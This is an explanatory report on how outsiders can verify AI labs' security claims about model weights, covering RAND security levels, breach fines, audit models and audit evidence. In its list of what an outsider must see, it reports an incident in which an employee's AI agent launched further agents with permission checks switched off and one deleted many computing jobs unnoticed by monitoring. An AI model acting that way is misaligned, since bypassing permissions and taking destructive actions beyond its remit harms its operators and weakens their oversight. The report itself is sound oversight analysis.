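# Verifying AI Labs' Security Claims: Audits, Penetration Tests, Breach Reports and Other Evidence

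## What labs claim about their security and what outsiders can see

AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Most of them keep their best models on guarded servers, sell access over the internet, and tell customers and governments that they protect the models from theft. Verifying such a claim means finding out, from outside the company, how well the models are actually protected. This is difficult because outsiders cannot see the protections directly, and because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, so nothing is missing after a theft.

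### What there is to steal

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Training starts from more or less random values and adjusts them, on thousands of chips, until the model gives useful answers. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it gets the result of the lab's spending on chips, data and research without having to train the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both since replaced by newer models. A thief would then need only the model's architecture (the layout into which the weights fit), which it may be possible to work out from the weights, and chips to run the model. At the time, running it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

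Nobody can recall a leaked copy of a model's weights. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French lab Mistral in early 2024. Some labs publish their weights deliberately, so those weights no longer need to be kept secret.

The theft of a model can harm people who never dealt with the lab, as well as the lab itself. Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests and run filters around them. Whoever holds stolen weights can remove the safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a conference talk on protecting data centres and weights, and the filters no longer apply because they stay on the lab's servers. The thief could then use the model to attack hospitals or to help make a pathogen. Nevo argued in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that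 companies bear only a fraction of the potential harm, and gave the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden backdoor for use in wartime, which does not change the company's peacetime profits at all. A lab's commercial interest in secrecy is real, but it is weak evidence that the lab protects its models as well as the public would want.

### RAND's attackers and levels

A claim that a lab is secure means little unless it specifies which attackers the lab is secure against. RAND defined five classes of attacking operation by the people, time and money involved, and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the same classes to the protection of research know-how. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it, so the table lists only one control that first appears at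 each level.

| Attacking operation | Rough resources | Level meant to stop it | One control at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Multifactor authentication |
| Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Weights only on servers, never on local devices |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | SL3 | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
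| Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4 | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

The limit on outgoing data slows the theft of frontier model weights, which run to terabytes. Through a connection capped at one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file takes about twelve days to leave, which gives defenders time to notice even if every other control has failed.

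RAND built the scale from interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, and RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about what would stop the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND also warned that its lists of controls are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so when someone describes a lab as "at SL3", no examiner has certified that it is.

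Work to turn the levels into standards is under way. The agenda of a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026), the US standards agency, listed talks on a RAND SL3 standard and on a government framework for AI data centres. The agency's own guidance, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), was a draft open for comment until late September.

SL5 is the least settled level. In 2024 RAND called it "currently not possible". Version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues) was published in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from the labs. It is meant to give labs the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft calls for a network with no outside connections and, inside it, "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only approved and signed code may run. Anything too large for an enclave's outgoing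 connection would have to travel on encrypted physical media, and according to the draft, this could make training across several sites infeasible. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. It also makes the company's own chief security officer or site security manager the authority that accredits a facility, so an outsider could read the whole standard and still have only the company's word that a building meets it.

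In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public page of dated goals, that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, mainly to measure how much isolation reduced productivity. The prototypes lacked matching physical security, but Anthropic planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

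### What labs publish

Labs' security claims reach the public in three main forms. One is the safety framework, a company policy that promises stronger protection once models become more dangerous. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that Anthropic had taken such a step by applying its ASL-3 standard, which is meant partly to keep outsiders from stealing model weights. Other frameworks promised less, at least in 2025. Nevo noted that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event, and that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks for models that significantly raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, says OpenAI committed to adding controls during development once a model reaches its "Critical" threshold, but calls the details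 vague or missing.

Certificates are the second form. A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on whether a company's controls meet criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company's system for managing information security meets the international standard. Outside auditors do the checking for both, but the company has a large say in the scope and choice of controls, and neither document certifies that the company could stop a particular class of attacker.

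The third form, a statement about named attackers, is the most informative. Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks from its models contains one. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), written from a security practitioner's point of view, the ASL-3 protections cover criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage. They exclude sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard of protecting against these attackers. Anthropic's ASL-3 is easily confused with RAND's SL3, a level that is supposed to stop even an insider as well placed as a senior member of the research team.

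### Checking one sentence

Anthropic's roadmap gives a current claim to work with. The company hopes and expects that its measures will keep it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It also says that it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. To check the claim, an outsider would have to see at least the following:

- The working definition of "most attackers". The exclusion of sophisticated insiders, for instance, could cover very different groups depending on whether the staff of the cloud companies that host the weights count as insiders.
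- Every place that holds a copy of the weights, and every person and program able to read one. As RAND observed, a single less secure copy can undo an otherwise comprehensive defence.
- The controls with their exceptions. Anthropic's August report lists ten, including approval by two people for access to weights and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. The published version withholds caveats on six of the ten and does not identify the six.
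- Records showing that the controls ran, on all the relevant machines, for months. The same report describes an employee whose use of AI Anthropic neither logged nor automatically monitored. That employee's AI agent, working on a cluster with very sensitive resources, launched further agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. The damage revealed what had happened; the monitoring did not.
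- The results of attempted break-ins by people as skilled as the attackers in scope, together with the rules those people worked under.
- The history of intrusions and near misses, and some reason to think that the lab would notice a new one.

The public sees only parts of this. Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap with its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the board. It explains the redactions partly by the need to keep information from attackers. That is a fair reason, but a lab hiding something embarrassing could give the same one. Asking a lab directly also has limits. After Anthropic disclosed three security incidents involving its models, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, sent the company questions. A follow-up letter from the office listed those it said Anthropic had "failed to fully answer", including whether the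 company could affirm that there had been only three incidents.

### What level have the labs reached?

Informed outsiders have guessed at the labs' security levels. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, put most frontier labs at the end of SL2 and on the way to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some much lower. She said this was her own estimate and "not publicly stated anywhere". A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed the labs broadly at SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said only that most frontier developers might already be implementing the measures at the lower levels. On the top level, Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state.

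These judgements agree reasonably well with each other and with Anthropic's own admission about state attackers. They deserve less confidence than that agreement suggests, because none of the people who made them reports having inspected a lab. Thiergart relied on her dealings with the companies. The essay gives no measurement for its overall rating and draws on published documents and press reports of lapses. According to those documents, Anthropic lets only approved programs run on certain systems, which is an SL4 measure, but limits outgoing data through the network, where SL4 requires hardware. A lab can evidently have some SL4 measures without being at SL4, since a level also requires everything in the levels below it. The best available summary is probably that labs are around SL3 and not safe from a determined state, but for any particular lab this could be off by a level in either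 direction.

### Effort, posture and outcome

Much confusion about security evidence comes from conflating effort, posture and outcome, which don't always go together. Effort is the money and staff a lab commits to security and the inconvenience it accepts. Posture is the set of protections actually in place on a given day. Outcome is whether anyone got in.

A lab can work on its safeguards and still lack the protection it intended. Anthropic had built filters to block help with biological weapons, but from May 2025 until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic from the outside firms that supply human feedback on its models. The gap covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. The lapse created a risk of misuse rather than theft, and a later review of the transcripts Anthropic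 had kept found no evidence of concerning misuse. Still, for eleven months Anthropic was mistaken about its own security posture, as anyone relying on its published commitments would have been.

Security incidents, or the lack of them, are hard to interpret as evidence of how secure a lab is. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned in April 2026 that contractors had obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among its most capable. It cut off the access within 90 minutes, and nobody took weights. That response was arguably quick, but Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip, after Mythos Preview had been within reach for about two weeks, which suggests that its detection was weaker. A lab with no known incidents is even harder to judge, because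 it may have strong defences, may not yet have faced a serious attacker, or may have an undetected intruder now.

The main kinds of evidence differ in which of these they reach:

- Audits and formal security assessments examine posture, largely through documents and interviews. An Illinois law and a White House accord, both from 2026, call for outside audits.
- Penetration tests and red-team exercises, which are authorised attacks, test posture directly, within whatever limits the lab sets.
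- Incident reports disclose outcomes, provided that the lab detects them.
- Staff testimony and court cases can expose effort, including the spending that managers refused.
- Tamper-evident logs and cryptographic reports from chips record the posture of particular machines as they run.
- Insurance underwriting turns an insurer's view of effort and posture into a price.

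## Economic theory: regulating effort that cannot be observed

A regulator that wants labs to be better protected has to get them to put more effort into security, but it cannot observe that effort. Economists call this problem hidden action, or moral hazard. An agent chooses how hard to work, and a principal bears some of the consequences but cannot observe the choice. For example, a driver is the agent of an insurer, and an employee is the agent of an employer. Here the lab is the agent and the regulator is the principal, acting for the people whom a stolen model could hurt.

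Ordering a lab to be careful achieves little if nobody can tell whether it obeyed. The regulator can instead tie penalties to things it does see, such as breaches or audit results, and set them so that taking care costs the lab less than not doing so. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. All seven were motivated by the belief that market forces alone would not create this incentive.

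### A fine on breaches

A worked example shows how large the penalties have to be. The figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that low security effort saves a lab $100 million a year, net of its own expected losses from breaches. The chance of a breach in any year is 10% with low effort and 4% with high effort. The lab detects and reports 30% of its breaches, and the rest stay unknown. The lab cares only about its average costs.

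If a breach does $50 billion of harm to other people, high effort prevents $3 billion of expected harm a year for $100 million. The effort is well worth it for society, but the lab bears the whole cost while other people get the benefit.

Now let the regulator fine every detected breach. A careless lab pays the fine with a probability of 3.0% a year (10% × 30%) and a careful lab with a probability of 1.2% (4% × 30%). The fine deters carelessness only if the difference outweighs the saving:

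fine > $100 million ÷ (0.06 × 0.3) ≈ $5.6 billion

The fine has to be about 56 times the saving because carelessness raises the lab's chance of paying it by only 1.8 percentage points.

This calculation holds the chance of detection fixed, whatever the lab's effort. In practice, keeping good logs and having people read them is a large part of security effort. If high effort also raises the chance of detection to 80%, the careful lab has a detected breach in 3.2% of years (4% × 80%), against 3.0% for the careless one. The $5.6 billion fine then costs the careful lab about $11 million a year more on average, and a larger fine widens the gap. The lab's cheapest response is to stop looking for intruders, since it is fined only for breaches that are detected.

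Companies that hire outside security providers face a similar problem. *Outsourcing Information Security*, an article in *Management Science*, analysed contracts in which neither the client nor the provider can be sure whether a breach has occurred. A provider responsible for both prevention and detection has a significant disincentive to detect breaches, presumably because each one it finds is evidence that its prevention failed. Hiring separate providers eases this problem but misaligns incentives in a different way.

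The regulator could instead fine the breaches that the lab missed. A careless lab misses a breach in 7% of years and a careful one in 0.8%. If outsiders later uncover half of these, a fine of $3.2 billion is enough, and it no longer discourages the lab from looking for breaches. Outsiders sometimes find what a lab has missed, as the tip to Anthropic about Mythos Preview showed. But the fine is still in the billions, and the regulator can impose it only if somebody else notices the breach.

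### Which signals are worth having

In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) models an agent whose pay depends on an outcome produced by both private effort and chance. He then adds a signal that both sides can see, such as a supervisor's report. Using the signal in the contract can make both sides better off if and only if it carries information about effort that the outcome does not already contain, a result now called the informativeness principle.

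In symbols, let *a* be the effort, *x* the outcome and *y* the signal. The signal is worthless when the joint probability of *x* and *y* splits into two factors:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

Effort appears only in the factor *h*, which does not involve the signal *y*, so anyone who knows the outcome learns nothing more about effort from *y*. If the probability cannot be factored this way, even a very noisy signal has some value.

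A signal can be useful even if it doesn't measure effort. In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down, but the machine contains a part he can't control. Learning which part failed improves the contract, because the owner can then tell how much to blame the repairman. Forensic evidence about the attacker is useful after a breach for the same reason, since a theft that took a state agency years reflects less badly on a lab than one by an amateur.

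In the worked example, a regulator initially thinks a lab is 50% likely to be careless. If care raises the chance of detecting a breach to 80%, a detected breach should lower that estimate only to 48%, so it is almost no evidence of carelessness. Suppose the regulator also sends in an auditor every year, who fails a careless lab 70% of the time and a careful one 10% of the time. A failed audit alone should raise the estimate from 50% to 88%. Carelessness now raises the chance of a penalty by 60 percentage points, so the penalty need only exceed $100 million ÷ 0.6, or about $167 million, to deter it. A careful lab would still pay an average of $17 million a year in penalties for failing audits it should have passed.

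The table compares the possible triggers for a penalty. In every row below the first, the careful lab detects 80% of its breaches. All the figures are illustrative.

| What triggers the penalty | Yearly chance, careless lab | Yearly chance, careful lab | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected breach, if both labs detect 30% | 3.0% | 1.2% | $5.6 billion |
| Detected breach | 3.0% | 3.2% | No fine works |
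| Missed breach that outsiders find | 3.5% | 0.4% | $3.2 billion |
| Failed yearly audit | 70% | 10% | $167 million |
| Failed audit, held at random in one year out of four | 17.5% | 2.5% | $667 million |
| Failed audit, held only after a detected breach | 2.1% | 0.32% | $5.6 billion |

The last two rows represent ways to save money that Holmstrom discussed: checking at random and checking only after a bad outcome. Both kinds of check remain informative. But audits triggered by a detected breach are so rare that the penalty is again in the billions, although it falls mainly on the careless.

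The informativeness principle is more limited than it may seem. Holmstrom pointed out that it does not establish how valuable a signal is, which matters when the signal costs money. Detected breaches in the second row are still informative in his sense, because 3.2% differs from 3.0%, but to use that difference the regulator would have to pay labs more than $50 billion for every breach they found. He also noted that an informative signal may not help if the contract has to take some simple fixed form. Under a statute that allows only fines for breaches, for example, a regulator cannot use an audit, however good. His proof relies on a mathematical shortcut, checking only that the agent would not gain by changing its effort slightly. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a condition that also covers large changes, such as a lab skipping a whole security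 programme.

This seems to conflict with Harris and Raviv (1979), who found no gain from monitoring an agent that is indifferent to risk, as the lab in the example is. In their model, such an agent doesn't need to be watched if it bears the full consequences of its actions. A lab would therefore have to pay for all the harm its breaches cause, which can't work because most breaches stay unknown and the harm may exceed anything the lab could pay. So audits help a regulator mainly because outcomes are hidden and fines are limited, whereas monitoring helps in Holmstrom's model because it spares a risk-averse agent from being penalized for bad luck.

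### Effort moves to what is measured

A new problem arises when an auditor can check only some kinds of security work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied agents with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. They began with a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect pupils' curiosity and clear writing, and argued that a fixed salary would be better.

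The model supports the opponents under certain conditions. A contractor divides his time between a measurable task, such as finishing on schedule, and an unmeasurable one, such as attention to detail. An hour of either task takes him the same effort. He will do a certain amount of work without any bonus and is willing to divide it as the client asks. The job is worth nothing without the unmeasurable task, but any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes him spend all his time on punctuality. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best linear contract in this case has no bonus, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

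That is an extreme case. More generally, they found that the best reward for a measured task (1), when another task (2) goes unmeasured, is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the principal's benefits from a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much harder one task becomes as the agent works more on the other, and C₂₂ is how much harder the unmeasured task becomes as the agent does more of it. When the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the reward should be smaller, possibly zero. When work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should be larger.

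Security work includes both cases. A complete inventory of every copy of the weights satisfies an auditor and also makes intruders easier to find, so rewarding it is safe. Writing policies for an auditor to read takes engineers' time away from hunting for intruders. In the worked example, suppose a careless lab can spend $20 million a year on preparing for the audit, which cuts its chance of failing from 70% to 20% and leaves its actual security unchanged. Real care now costs $80 million more than preparing for the audit and reduces the chance of failing by only 10 percentage points. The necessary penalty rises from $167 million to $800 million.

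Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggested remedies that do not require better measurement. A principal can restrict what the agent is able to do, which partly substitutes for rewarding good behaviour. A hardware limit on outgoing data, as at RAND's SL4, is one such restriction. Once an inspector has confirmed it is in place, the regulator depends less on how diligent the staff are. A principal can also put measurable and unmeasurable tasks into separate jobs, so that rewards for the measurable work do not draw anyone away from the rest. This would favour separating the people at a lab who prepare evidence for auditors from those who look for intruders.

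### Breach reporting backed by audits

Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, built a model much closer to the regulator's actual problem. They asked whether a law that makes firms report breaches to an authority improves security. Their assumptions were:

- Two identical firms represent the economy. Each chooses an amount *x* to spend on security, and an attack on its own systems succeeds with probability 20⁻ˣ, so each further unit of spending helps less.
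- A breach at one firm can spread to the other. The authority uses reports to advise firms, which reduces the spread.
- A breach costs the firm 1 unit directly. Firms detect 80% of their breaches, a rate that Laube and Böhme called optimistic.
- Reporting a breach costs the firm a further amount *D*, in paperwork and possible damage to its reputation.
- The regulator audits firms at random with probability *A*. An audit uncovers every unreported breach, and the firm then pays *D* plus a sanction *S*, which they set at 1 unit.

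A firm that has found a breach can report it and pay *D* for certain, or hide it and pay A × (D + S) on average. It reports only if

A ≥ D ÷ (D + S)

Without audits, *A* is zero and no firm reports, however large the sanction. If the cost of disclosure equals the sanction, the regulator must audit half of all firms. Germany had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, so Laube and Böhme calculated that it would need over 40,000 audits. A heavier sanction would allow fewer audits, but it would also punish firms that never knew of their breach, since an audit cannot tell whether a firm hid a breach or was unaware of it. Too many audits would also lead firms to spend more on security than it is worth. The law reduced total costs only when breaches spread easily between firms, disclosure cost little, firms were good at detecting breaches and the authority gave useful advice. Laube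 and Böhme knew of no empirical evidence that authorities give useful advice.

Much of this pessimism comes from the number of firms, but there are so few leading AI labs that a regulator could audit all of them every year. The assumption that audits uncover every breach is much harder to accept when the intruder may be an intelligence service. If auditors find only one hidden breach in five, then even with yearly audits the sanction must be at least four times the cost of disclosure, *D*, which may be very large. Laube and Böhme cite research by Cavusoglu and colleagues, who found that firms lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a breach. For a lab worth $500 billion, that would be a loss of $10.5 billion, and the sanction would have to be at least $42 billion. This is a strong argument for confidential reporting, which reduces *D*.

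The model also fixes the detection rate at 80%, so whether a firm misses a breach is a matter of luck, and a sanction for missing one cannot encourage it to look harder. In the worked example, by contrast, a fine on missed breaches makes looking for them worthwhile. A companion paper, Laube and Böhme's *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), lets firms choose between prevention and detection. Firms under a reporting duty spent too much on detection and too little on prevention, although the way the authority enforced the duty could shift their priorities back towards prevention. A duty to report can therefore lead a lab to focus on detection at the expense of prevention, whereas a fine on the breaches it finds discourages it from looking.

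The formula for breach probability comes from Böhme (2012), *Security Audits Revisited*. Cointelegraph, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes him as writing that basic audits are "hardly ever useful" and that an audit's thoroughness has to fit the situation. The worked example helps show why. If an auditor who only reads documents failed 15% of careless labs and 10% of careful ones, the necessary penalty would be $2 billion, twelve times as much as with the better audit.

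### Where the model breaks down

The calculations so far assume that the lab can pay. Holmstrom's model limits penalties to the agent's wealth. Economists call the corresponding limit on companies limited liability, meaning that a company can lose no more than it owns. If the lab in the example can pay at most $1 billion, a fine on detected breaches raises the expected cost of carelessness by at most $18 million a year, while carelessness saves the lab $100 million. A fine of $5.6 billion would deter the lab no more than a fine of $1 billion, because it would go bankrupt first. The lab could pay the $167 million audit penalty, which is probably the best economic argument for audits. Regulators can also use non-financial sanctions. The enforcement tools that Mitch and colleagues list for a government-run regime include suspending a company's operations and publicising its failures.

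Rare, catastrophic losses also give a regulator very little experience to learn from. Assuming the better detection rate for careful labs, a careless lab has a 74% chance of going ten years without a detected breach, and a careful one has a 72% chance. A clean decade is therefore no evidence of care. The regulator also couldn't tell from a handful of labs whether the 10% and 4% probabilities were right, and every penalty in the table depends on such figures. If the first serious theft is irreversible, a fine comes too late to protect the people harmed by the theft.

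The model also assumes an honest auditor. A careless lab that is about to fail would gain from paying up to $167 million for a pass, which could easily be many times the auditor's fee. If a colluding auditor passes half of the careless labs it ought to fail, the failure rate for careless labs falls to 35% and the necessary penalty rises to $400 million. Even without a bribe, an auditor who wants the lab's business next year has a reason to be lenient. If the auditor is lax enough, a pass can be a bad sign. The blog Financial Cryptography (2006) quoted research on companies that certified websites as trustworthy without much checking, which found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

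### What the other kinds of evidence add

Mitch and colleagues combine audits with incident reports, government penetration tests and whistleblower protection for a government-run regime. Under the informativeness principle, each source in such a combination has to reveal something about effort that the others don't, so a second audit of the same documents adds little.

An outside audit covers a wide range of controls in years when nothing has gone wrong. A facility clearance or a defence contractor's assessment can add information about who owns the company, who works there and how it guards its buildings.

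Penetration tests and red-team exercises are harder to pass with paperwork alone. A red-team exercise also avoids the problem of a fine that punishes care, because the examiners know how many attacks they launched. Suppose they stage ten intrusions without warning, and a careful lab has an 80% chance of noticing each one, while a careless lab has a 30% chance. If a lab must notice at least six to pass, about 95% of careless labs fail and only 3% of careful ones do. A penalty of $109 million for failing is then enough. This works only if the staged attacks resemble real ones, and a lab that learns the rules in advance can prepare for only those ten attacks.

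A breach report is much better evidence of effort when it includes how the intruder got in, how long the intruder stayed and who noticed. Reports also provide a check on auditors, because an auditor whose clients keep having elementary breaches looks careless too. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, recommends using incident reports and independent test results to judge the quality of auditors and certifiers.

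Staff can testify to things that no inspection of machines would show, such as spending that managers refused. But those who come forward are not a random sample, and some have a grievance.

Legal penalties for false claims can make a lab's own statements more informative. Without them, a careless lab will sign the same self-attestation as a careful one, so the regulator learns nothing from the signature. If the penalties are severe enough, some careless labs will refuse to sign or will word the statement more narrowly, and the regulator can learn from that.

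Tamper-evident logs and remote attestation can provide very precise signals about the machines they cover. Holmstrom observed that when a signal reveals the agent's action exactly and high penalties are possible, even rare checks are enough. But a lab could still evade these checks by moving careless work to machines that produce no such records.

Insurers provide additional private monitoring and have their own money at risk. However, *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) warns that larger discounts for good security also give companies more reason to misstate their security.

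## Audits by outside examiners

The worked example assumed an auditor who fails most careless labs and few careful ones. Whether real auditors are nearly that accurate depends on what they can see and who chooses and pays them.

### How a security audit works

An audit starts with an agreement on scope, meaning the systems, offices and months that the auditor will examine. If a lab includes its customer-facing product but leaves out its research cluster, it can get a clean report even if it poorly protects the copies of the model weights on that cluster.

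The auditor then needs criteria to judge the lab against. In a SOC 2 examination these are fairly general, for instance that a company restricts access to sensitive systems. There is no accepted standard yet for guarding model weights, so an auditor will often have to judge a lab against its own safety framework, which favours labs that promised little.

One control that Anthropic listed in its August report requires two people to approve access to weights. The auditor reads the policy, the access lists and the records of past incidents to judge whether the rule would be effective if everybody followed it. Interviews help to show whether people do follow it. For example, an engineer who explains what happens at 3 a.m., when no second approver is awake, may describe an undocumented workaround.

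Auditors who check a random sample of records will probably find a habitual lapse but can easily miss a rare one, and a thief may need only one. Suppose staff gained access to the weights 2,000 times in a year and skipped the second approval 20 times. An auditor who checks 25 cases at random has a 78% chance of seeing no violation, and would have to check about 280 to have a 95% chance of catching one. If staff skipped the approval in 10% of cases, an auditor checking 25 would have only a 7% chance of missing the problem.

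The auditor also draws the sample from a list that the lab supplies, so a copy of the weights that nobody recorded cannot appear in the sample. Anthropic's lapse with its contractor filters shows that such a gap can arise by accident, since the records an auditor would have sampled were missing too.

Finally, the auditor writes an opinion. Many fields distinguish between limited assurance, where the auditor found nothing to suggest that the company's claims are wrong, and reasonable assurance, where the auditor gathered enough evidence to say that they are right in all important respects. A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. A customer who sees only a badge on a website doesn't learn the report's type, its scope or the exceptions the auditor noted.

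### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposed a scale for how much an audit of an AI lab proves. Its AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) rate the auditor's confidence, whereas RAND's security levels (SLs) rate the lab's protection. After an AAL-3 audit, an auditor could be very confident that a lab is only at SL2.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor gets to see | What the auditor can still miss |
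|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Models through a programming interface, with safety filters on or off; written statements; a few key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Parts of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; records of decisions and past incidents; staff from several departments | Problems in anything outside the sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud |
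| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, any process or decision, and internal messages about safety and security | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs from all infrastructure; sites and staff at short notice | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

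At AAL-1, auditors take the lab's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. For example, they repeat a sample of the lab's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. AAL-3 auditors may examine anything that worries them, and someone other than the lab must pay them. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that a well-resourced lab is actively cheating. Brundage and colleagues suggest that it might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

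They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might include, for example, any company that within the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. AAL-1 was already practical, since evaluators had carried out some assessments at that level by January 2026, and even a short outside assessment is worth more than a company's own claims. AAL-2 still needed agreed methods and better ways of protecting a lab's secrets from its auditors, which they thought possible by mid-2026. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible, though both might become possible in 2027 with heavy investment. Because higher levels also cost more, they would match the level to the severity of the risk and the company's incentive to cut corners.

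For the largest labs, arranging access is probably harder than paying for audits. Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain, but several million dollars a year would be small beside the $100 million that a lab saves by being careless in the worked example. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have some interest in audits becoming more common.

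An AAL-1 audit reveals very little about a lab's protection against theft. The auditor spends most of the time testing a model through an interface, which shows how the model behaves but almost nothing about the servers that store its weights. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may protect its public product with sound login checks and abuse monitoring while leaving its weight storage and training machines comparatively exposed, and they note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies. An AAL-2 audit can catch basic failures of security controls, but only at AAL-3 would auditors have directly verified every important part of a lab's information security. If the leading labs reach the near-term goal, regulators should be able to spot a negligent lab, but they still won't know whether one that looks diligent could keep out a state attacker.

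### Do audits find bad security?

The payment-card industry provides a rare direct test of examiners. Visa, Mastercard and the other card companies require online shops to meet a common security standard and pass a quarterly scan, in which an outside company probes the shop's website remotely. For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built a shop with 35 known flaws, 29 of which a remote scan could in principle find. They ordered scans from six companies and acted like a shop owner who wants only the certificate. They fixed only what had to be fixed to pass, and ordered new scans until the shop passed.

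| Price of the scanning service | On the industry's approved list? | Flaws found at first, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

The columns do not add up to 29 because scanners reported some flaws without requiring a fix, and some fixes also removed other flaws. The services at $2,995 and $495 gave the same results because one uses the other's scanning system. Even the best scanner passed a shop with seven flaws that the industry's rules required the owner to fix. All six passed a shop that sent sensitive information, such as login details, over an unencrypted connection. None detected either of two flaws that let an attacker send commands to the shop's database through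 a login form.

Rahaman and colleagues ran their own, gentler scanner on 1,203 live shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them.

Approval evidently helped a little, but it did not guarantee a good scan. To be approved, a scanning company has to pass a supervised test on a mock system, so all four approved companies had found some flaws when they knew they were being checked. Price was a poor guide to quality. Incentives may partly explain the weak results, since shops choose their own scanner and a strict one makes more work for them, but the experiment does not show how much was due to leniency and how much to technical weakness.

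These were cheap automated scans, whereas an audit of an AI lab would involve people on site. Rahaman and colleagues could not test on-site card audits, which only the larger merchants need. They mention that the American retailer Target held a certificate of compliance when it lost the data of 40 million cards in 2013. A chain of that size would normally have needed an on-site audit, but a single breach is weak evidence of how often such audits go wrong.

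Since the mid-2000s, American rules have required hospitals, doctors and insurers to analyse the risks to their electronic patient records. For years, these organisations mostly judged their own compliance. The US Department of Health and Human Services audited 166 of them and 41 of their contractors. Its *2016–2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) found that only 14% of the audited organisations and 17% of the contractors were substantially meeting the duty to analyse risks.

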